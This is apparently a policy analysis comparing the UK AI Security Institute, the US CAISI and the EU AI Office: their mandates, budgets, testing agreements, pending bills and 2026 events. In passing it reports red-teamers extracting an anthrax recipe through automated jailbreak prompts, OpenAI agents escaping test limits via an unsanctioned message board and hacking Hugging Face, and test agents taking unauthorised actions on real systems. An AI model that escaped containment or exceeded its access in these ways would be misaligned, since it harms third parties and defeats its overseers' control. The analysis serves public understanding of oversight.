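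The institute is part of a government department and has no basis in an act of Parliament. Ministers can therefore reorganise or close it without a vote. Labour had planned an AI bill that would make it an arm's-length body, Jackson reports, but never introduced one. When the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, its website still placed it in the technology department, which Burnham had abolished in July. Narayan now works from the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

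Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and says it received £240 million from the government in 2025, enough for between three and four years at that rate. A New York Times story, carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put total government backing at £360 million. The institute's annual budget is almost nine times that of the equivalent American body, which gets about $10 million a year. The institute says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Mint reports that many of them took a pay cut to join.

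### From agreement to report

An evaluation starts with an agreement between the institute and a developer. For some tests, the developer supplies a version of the model with weaker safeguards than customers will get, so that testers can see what it can do when it doesn't refuse.

The institute then measures the model's abilities with Inspect, testing software that its engineers wrote and anyone can download. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the results. In a cyber test, for example, the testers might put an AI agent on a network of practice computers, tell it to steal a file and record how far it gets. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), several other national institutes also use Inspect.

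The institute also tests AI models' safeguards. The New York Times watched four of its experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Xander Davies, who leads this "red team" of simulated attackers, said the team had also broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

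Davies's team gives its results to the company, which tries to fix any problems and reports back. The institute also shares what it learns with the security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, so that they can protect infrastructure such as power stations and hospitals. The developer may publish a summary in the system card, a document released with a new model, or the institute may publish a separate report.

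| Stage | What the developer decides | What the institute decides |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Whether to share a model, which version and when | Whether to test it |
| Testing | How much time and access to allow | Which risks to test, and how |
| Feedback | Whether to fix the flaws | What to recommend, and what to tell security agencies |
| Release | Whether and when to launch | Nothing |
| Publication | What goes into the system card | What to publish itself, within any promise of confidentiality |

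The process can leave gaps even when the developer is willing. At a July 2026 hearing in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify that the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan replied that the institute had evaluated the models, and he offered the committee more detail. Both men could be right, because a team can run many tests and still not see the version that reaches customers.

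### What the tests have found

The institute's early access was most clearly useful in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model but didn't release it to the public because it feared the model would find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers told companies that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model it had assessed before. Without access, the institute would have had to rely almost entirely on Anthropic's own description.

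The ministers' letter also cited the institute's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the faster rate, capabilities would grow eightfold in a year instead of about threefold. A company that planned to replace its old software over three years would have reason to do so sooner.

The institute's findings about safeguards are just as useful. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. Its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, as the MP Chi Onwurah reminded Narayan at the February hearing. Only somebody who tests several companies' models can show that they all have this weakness.

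The same report looked for signs that models might act on their own. It found early signs of the abilities involved, but only in controlled experiments, and it found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes cyber tests that the institute ran seven months later, from 25 to 28 July 2026, on agents powered by Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Across 122 runs it recorded 19 unauthorised actions, or about one for every six runs, and some agents reached real systems outside the test. The institute found no real-world harm, but the incidents show that government testers can cause the kind of incident they are trying to prevent. The earlier tests were different, so comparing the results doesn't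 measure a trend, but it shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date.

### What the law allows

The institute has no statutory power to obtain a model. Developers deal with it voluntarily, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights points out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

The UK AI Security Institute can't delay a model's release. In July, when Maynard told Narayan, the minister, that Britain couldn't stop these models from being released, Narayan agreed: "We cannot stop those models." The institute has said since its launch that it doesn't certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them.

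It is less clear when the institute can publish what it learns from a developer. No act gives it a special power to do so, but none seems to require the developer's permission, so like any other part of government it can publish its own findings unless it has promised not to or would breach a duty of confidence. Mint reports that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The testing agreements are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether a company can veto a report or only ask for trade secrets to be removed. The institute's need for access to future models probably constrains it more than any contract. If it published a damaging report against a company's wishes, the company could stop sharing its models.

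On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of partners and did not give it to the institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The reason had little to do with the institute's conduct. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

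The White House reversed its position in October, 17 days after Politico's report and following lobbying by Narayan. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country dependent on another's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any deal is, but that he was confident Britain could test the latest models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

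A British law probably would not have got the institute access to Mythos 5.1 any sooner. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, so the government could not have made testing a condition of selling it in Britain. A company given conflicting instructions by London and Washington would also probably obey its home government. A law would be more useful for the majority of models, which companies do want to sell to British customers.

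Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the episode that the institute should rely less on privileged access and do more of the work that Britain controls, such as setting requirements for private firms that test AI. Britain's accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. This would make the institute more useful if the Americans cut off its access again, although private testers also need access to models.

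### Calls for a regulator

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, argued that the UK AISI had built world-class technical skill but that its findings did not lead to regulatory action. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when it identifies harm. When the red team got past a chatbot's safeguards, such a regulator could have kept the chatbot off the British market until the developer fixed them.

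Soon afterwards, news emerged that OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In a letter of 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, gave its own answer to that question on 14 September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report followed an inquiry of more than a year, with over 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and cameras that recognise people's faces in public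 without their consent. It concluded that the law puts too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI and too little on the companies that design it. For example, an employer who buys a biased recruitment tool may be liable for discrimination, even though only the developer could have found the bias in the training data.

The committee wants an AI bill and a single independent body with statutory powers over AI in every sector. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that this body could issue codes of practice and impose sanctions. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain in *AI & Human Rights* that it could also test new systems before they go on sale and withdraw risky ones, but they object that a single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to judge both a hospital's software and a law firm's.

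The regulators were less keen on an overhaul. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, and that those who gave evidence in February asked mainly for more money and closer cooperation. The privacy regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", as quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators have an interest in keeping their remits, but they also know which cases they fail to pursue because they lack staff rather than legal powers.

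Much of the committee's evidence concerns harms that the UK AISI stopped studying in 2025. This evidence is a good argument for stronger rules on how employers, police forces and prisons use AI, but it is less relevant to whether anyone should be able to demand access to an unreleased frontier model.

The best evidence on that point is in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. This is the committee that had questioned Narayan in July, under a new name. Labour MPs hold seven of its eleven seats, so the government can't dismiss the report as the opposition's work. It identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards for AI:

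- no definition of which harms and risks are acceptable
- no legal power to get access to models
- no independent verification of developers' safety claims
- too little control over training, containment and use inside the company
- no duty to produce evidence of safety before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights
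- weak rules on liability and compensation
- too little protection for whistleblowers

Developers assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the companies apply different safety thresholds and each judges for itself whether it has met them. A model that one company holds back could therefore meet another's standard. Former employees also described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from raising concerns. This weakens the case for relying on insiders to report problems when outside testers don't have access.

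Giving the UK AISI the right to test models would close only one of the ten gaps. The committee therefore wants an AI safety and security bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training, block releases and suspend services already in use. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers would need a new assessment whenever a model's abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially, which would help with cases like GPT-5.5.

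The committee itself had difficulty getting evidence from the institute. In Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, the chair complained that a July request to meet the institute was not confirmed until September. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. A statute could require the institute to report regularly to Parliament, whatever powers it gave the institute over companies.

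### The government's position

The government prefers to regulate AI where people use it. Narayan told the human rights committee in February that discrimination, privacy and other laws apply the same way whether a decision comes from an AI system or from simpler statistics. He compared AI to the internet rather than to a medicine, because it has so many uses, and said good rules were easier to write for a specific harm. When ministers noticed that some chatbots fell outside the online safety law, for example, they asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. He also thought fixed rules would be poorly suited to a fast-changing technology.

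This approach depends on somebody noticing the gaps. Onwurah asked whether the government had completed a review of them, which MPs had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had not seen a review covering AI as a whole, and could not say whether regulators outside his department had done their own. Most of these laws also apply only after a product is in use, which is tolerable if a chatbot gives bad shopping advice but much less so if a model helps someone make a weapon. This is why the government has the UK AISI test models before they are in use.

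In July, Narayan argued that Britain already had the early access to AI models for testing that a law was supposed to deliver. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had early access because of a statute, and Britain was the only one with early access to the leading closed models. He said Britain had earned this with skilled staff, although none of the companies was British or trained its models in Britain. He did not rule out a statute but saw no reason to replace a method that worked. He also said Britain could not stop capable Chinese models, which anyone can download, so it had to make its hospitals, banks and power networks harder to attack.

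The argument about Chinese models is a good reason to invest in defences, but not to let American companies refuse a test. The claim about access looked much weaker less than two months later, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Narayan had already softened his position a little by then. In August he said the government would consider making tests compulsory if that became the right way to protect the public, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

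By the autumn he was more dismissive again, telling Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but nothing forbids the training. A ban on training in Britain would also not cover models trained in California, which are the ones the institute tests.

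The government currently prefers to agree international principles first. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted them to come before a dedicated British bill. He had told the United Nations in September that Britain could act as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, and he plans to make AI the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

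Seeking an international agreement before legislating at home makes some sense, because the companies are American and Chinese and a shared standard would spare them from meeting a different one in each country. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations don't bind anyone. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Trump has already called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If a British bill has to wait for an agreement, he can delay it by refusing to sign. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also supports an international convention, but it wants ministers to publish their negotiating aims by mid-February 2027 and not to hold up protections at home while they negotiate.

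## What can the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a model if the developer agrees, evaluate models that anyone can download, and write voluntary guidance. It can't license a developer, fine one or stop a release. Most of the companies whose models the UK AISI tests are American, but CAISI has no more legal power over them than the UK AISI does, and much less money. The US government did force two frontier models offline in June 2026, but it used export controls, and CAISI had little say in the decision.

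### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British institute. Longterm Wiki lists the US institute's three goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and helping organisations that work on safety coordinate.

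Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Shortly before, he said people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The new mission kept the testing but changed its purpose. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government. The centre evaluates "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, compares American models with those of adversaries, and looks for back doors in foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The centre might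 therefore have to argue against foreign rules such as Australia's planned duties on frontier companies, even though its testers could help Australia apply them.

The longer name on that page dates from autumn 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) reports that Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the order places no obligations on companies. The centre's list of tasks now uses "SI" in place of "AI" but is nearly identical to the one that SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced in 2025. Journalists and members of Congress often still call the centre CAISI.

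### Budget, staff and leadership

CAISI has about $5 million in 2026 from a federal technology fund, on top of its $10 million a year from Congress, according to Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also says the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen. CAISI's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

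CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that the Commerce Department then made Raman, who runs NIST, acting director while it looked for a permanent one.

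In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. By November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think the change could bring CAISI more attention and money. More attention would help a body that powerful people have mostly ignored, but testers who answer to the president's advisers may find it harder to publish bad news about companies the president supports.

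### What CAISI tests and publishes

CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its partners include most of the leading American developers.

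Outsiders have seen few of the results. Transformer reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. ABC News wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had been asking why since August.

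The halt was not complete. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, which carries the centre's new name. The models named in the centre's recent assessments, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, are all Chinese. Their developers published the weights, so CAISI could test them without anyone's permission and without the risk of offending an American partner. Readers of these reports would learn more about the risks of Chinese models than about the risks of American models, which far more Americans use.

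Transformer reports that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses found by the UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but the comparison doesn't suggest that CAISI gained an advantage from being in the same country as the developers.

CAISI may have more influence through government purchasing. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, develop ways of assessing AI tools (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*). Developers can ignore voluntary guidance, but they have a good reason to pass a test that their customers use when deciding what to buy.

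### Orders and pledges in 2026

Nothing the president signed in 2026 gave CAISI power over companies. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced hacking abilities, before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The agencies designing the benchmark have to consult NIST but don't need its approval. The order therefore gave one of the most important technical judgements to the NSA rather than CAISI.

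Some officials had described the plan as an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump postponed a nearly identical draft in May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied against it. Both versions state that they don't authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

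Six AI companies signed a one-page accord with Trump in September that commits them to risk controls, outside audits and an internal team to check the controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from December. The companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and wanted an independent board to meet by 31 January 2027. The accord provides no penalty for missing these dates.

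Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report around the start of February 2027. Under its charter, the force will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

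### The export restriction of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because American export rules can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

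Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned that users could get around the safeguards that stopped Fable from finding software vulnerabilities. In LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Two days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, so it was objecting to how the government had used its power. A Pentagon official replied that national security mattered more than revenue.

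The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in dispute because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This made it harder for outsiders to judge whether the order was purely about the safeguards, and a public test result from CAISI might have helped them. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, and Fall was briefed on its abilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence. The treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, and the restriction was temporary.

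Export controls were fast and effective, but they are poorly suited to AI safety because they restrict who can have a technology without addressing whether it is safe for the people still allowed to use it. Under the order's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities, while a British hospital could not have used it to fix them. The order protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because Anthropic shut down the models completely.

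### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over information that CAISI can only request, and a company that refuses can end up in court. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported.

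The FTC can act only against unfair or deceptive practices. If a company told customers that it tested every model for dangerous abilities and then skipped the tests, the FTC could bring a deception case. It would have a weaker case against a company that had promised nothing. It also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then fine the company if it breaks the order.

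The voluntary accord has a little more legal weight than it seems to, because the FTC can hold a company to its public promises. Arnold & Porter say such commitments can also shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

### State laws and New York's oversight office

States have passed the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers. Under California's law, which took effect in January 2026, companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so the law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Australia's Medicare website.

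New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office will assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports.

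New York will then have a body devoted to overseeing frontier developers, which the federal government lacks. But the attorney general brings the court cases, and neither state's law lets officials demand a model for testing or delay its release. The reports will still be useful to federal agencies and foreign governments, because a company that has admitted to an incident in New York can hardly deny it to, for example, the Australian government.

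In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that aimed to override (pre-empt) state AI laws with federal policy. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that only Congress can create a national framework that overrides state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Bills to make CAISI permanent

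No statute establishes CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close it. Several bills would establish it in law without giving it any power to compel companies. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, a bill that would write the centre into law and have it develop voluntary standards.

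Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee approved a similar bill in June, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could then do much the same work, but a little better.

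Obernolte and Trahan had proposed much more in a draft on 4 June, which would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they later split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a vote on a combined bill in December.

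### Bills to create a regulator

Other proposals would give a federal agency the power to stop a model. None had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Who would test | Power to block | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security | Licensed private organisations | The commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; revision outlined in November |
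| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Department, including CAISI | Government evaluators inside companies | The commerce secretary could block a release or order an emergency halt | Discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department | The NSA | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations | Introduced in November |
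| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | No new testing body | The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident | Introduced in July |

**The FRONTIER Act** relies mainly on disclosure and outside review. Developers would publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to reviews by private organisations that the under secretary licenses. The government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that disobeyed a suspension order, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the act the least prescriptive of the three main proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

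**The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a full licensing system for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. The June order ruled out compulsory approval, but the same month the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Under a licensing law, developers would at least know which official decides and on what grounds.

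**The SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. It would let CAISI require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and maintain a given level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an agent broke into a hospital's records, for example, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer.

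This would turn CAISI from a body with no powers into one of the most powerful AI regulators in the world, and it would need many more people. Placing ten evaluators at each of the five companies it now works with would take 50 people, which may be more than its whole staff. The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months. If capabilities kept doubling every four months, the rate the UK AISI estimated in April, they would grow about 23-fold by then.

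The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model and allow an extension of another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This would protect developers from indefinite delay, but if the NSA had too few testers, a company could release a dangerous model before the review was finished.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that agent used an unreleased model and the incident began in a test. The bill might therefore not have applied to the case that prompted it, and Australia's bill will have to avoid the same gap. The penalty for defying an emergency order under the Act is up to $20 million a day.

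### Supporters and opponents

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who sponsored the NSA bill, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that voluntary testing can't replace a security review. He also says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. His argument is strong for government tests of weapons-related abilities, where testers may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. It is weaker for checks on whether a company follows its own safety plan, which an outside auditor could do.

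Trump has dismissed the idea that AI will take over the world as a "hoax" and said that strict regulation could bankrupt the companies calling for it. He has also said he doesn't want rules that get in the way of America's lead over China. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said Congress shouldn't rush. A delay in releasing an American model could matter in the competition with China, but the June shutdown shows that companies already face delays without a law, and with less warning than they would get under one.

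The dispute over state laws has done most to divide potential allies. The June draft would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that software industry groups supported the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to overriding state laws. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A patchwork does burden companies, but California's and New York's rules are similar enough that a company can largely follow both with one set of procedures.

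Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the revision may have won over critics of pre-emption but lost its main Republican supporter. The draft SAFE AI Act also leaves stronger state laws in place, and one of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy of Utah, is a Republican.

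All these bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, or up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

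## How do the bodies compare in mandate and powers?

Several bills before the US Congress would let a federal agency demand that a developer hand over a frontier model, or keep the model off the market. EU law already lets the AI Office require a developer to hand over a model on sale in the EU, and lets the European Commission fine the developer or restrict the model in all 27 member states. These powers date only from August 2026, and officials have barely begun to use them.

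### What the EU AI Office covers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in January 2024. Legally, the two are the same. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the EU's AI Act, defines every mention of the AI Office as a reference to the Commission.

The European AI Office promotes AI as well as policing it. Of the six units listed on the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, one deals with AI safety and another with regulation and compliance. The rest mostly encourage research and the use of AI in fields such as robotics and health.

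The office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models above the Act's training-compute threshold, but the Commission can also designate a model below it that it considers just as capable. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control as examples.

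Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A week before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 or later. But the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the enforcement powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

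The amendments gave the office sole charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, which would include a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model. For these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day that the company refuses to cooperate. The Act's provisions on models contain no equivalent right to enter premises, so officials may find it easier to inspect a company about its chatbot than about the underlying model.

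### From a conversation to a ban

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if those discussions fall short.

The mildest formal power is to demand documents. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets officials ask for the records that the Act requires a developer to keep, plus anything else they need to check compliance. They must set a deadline and warn the company about the fines for misleading answers.

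If the documents aren't enough to settle the matter, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows testing to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the office must first consult a board of member-state representatives.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), published in July 2026, sets out the detailed rules for these tests. Officials can ask for the weights, the source code and access to the computers that host the model, with as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. This is close to the "employee-like access" that Australia's parliamentary committee wants. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests, so that the developer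 can't see the testers' questions and train the model to answer them well.

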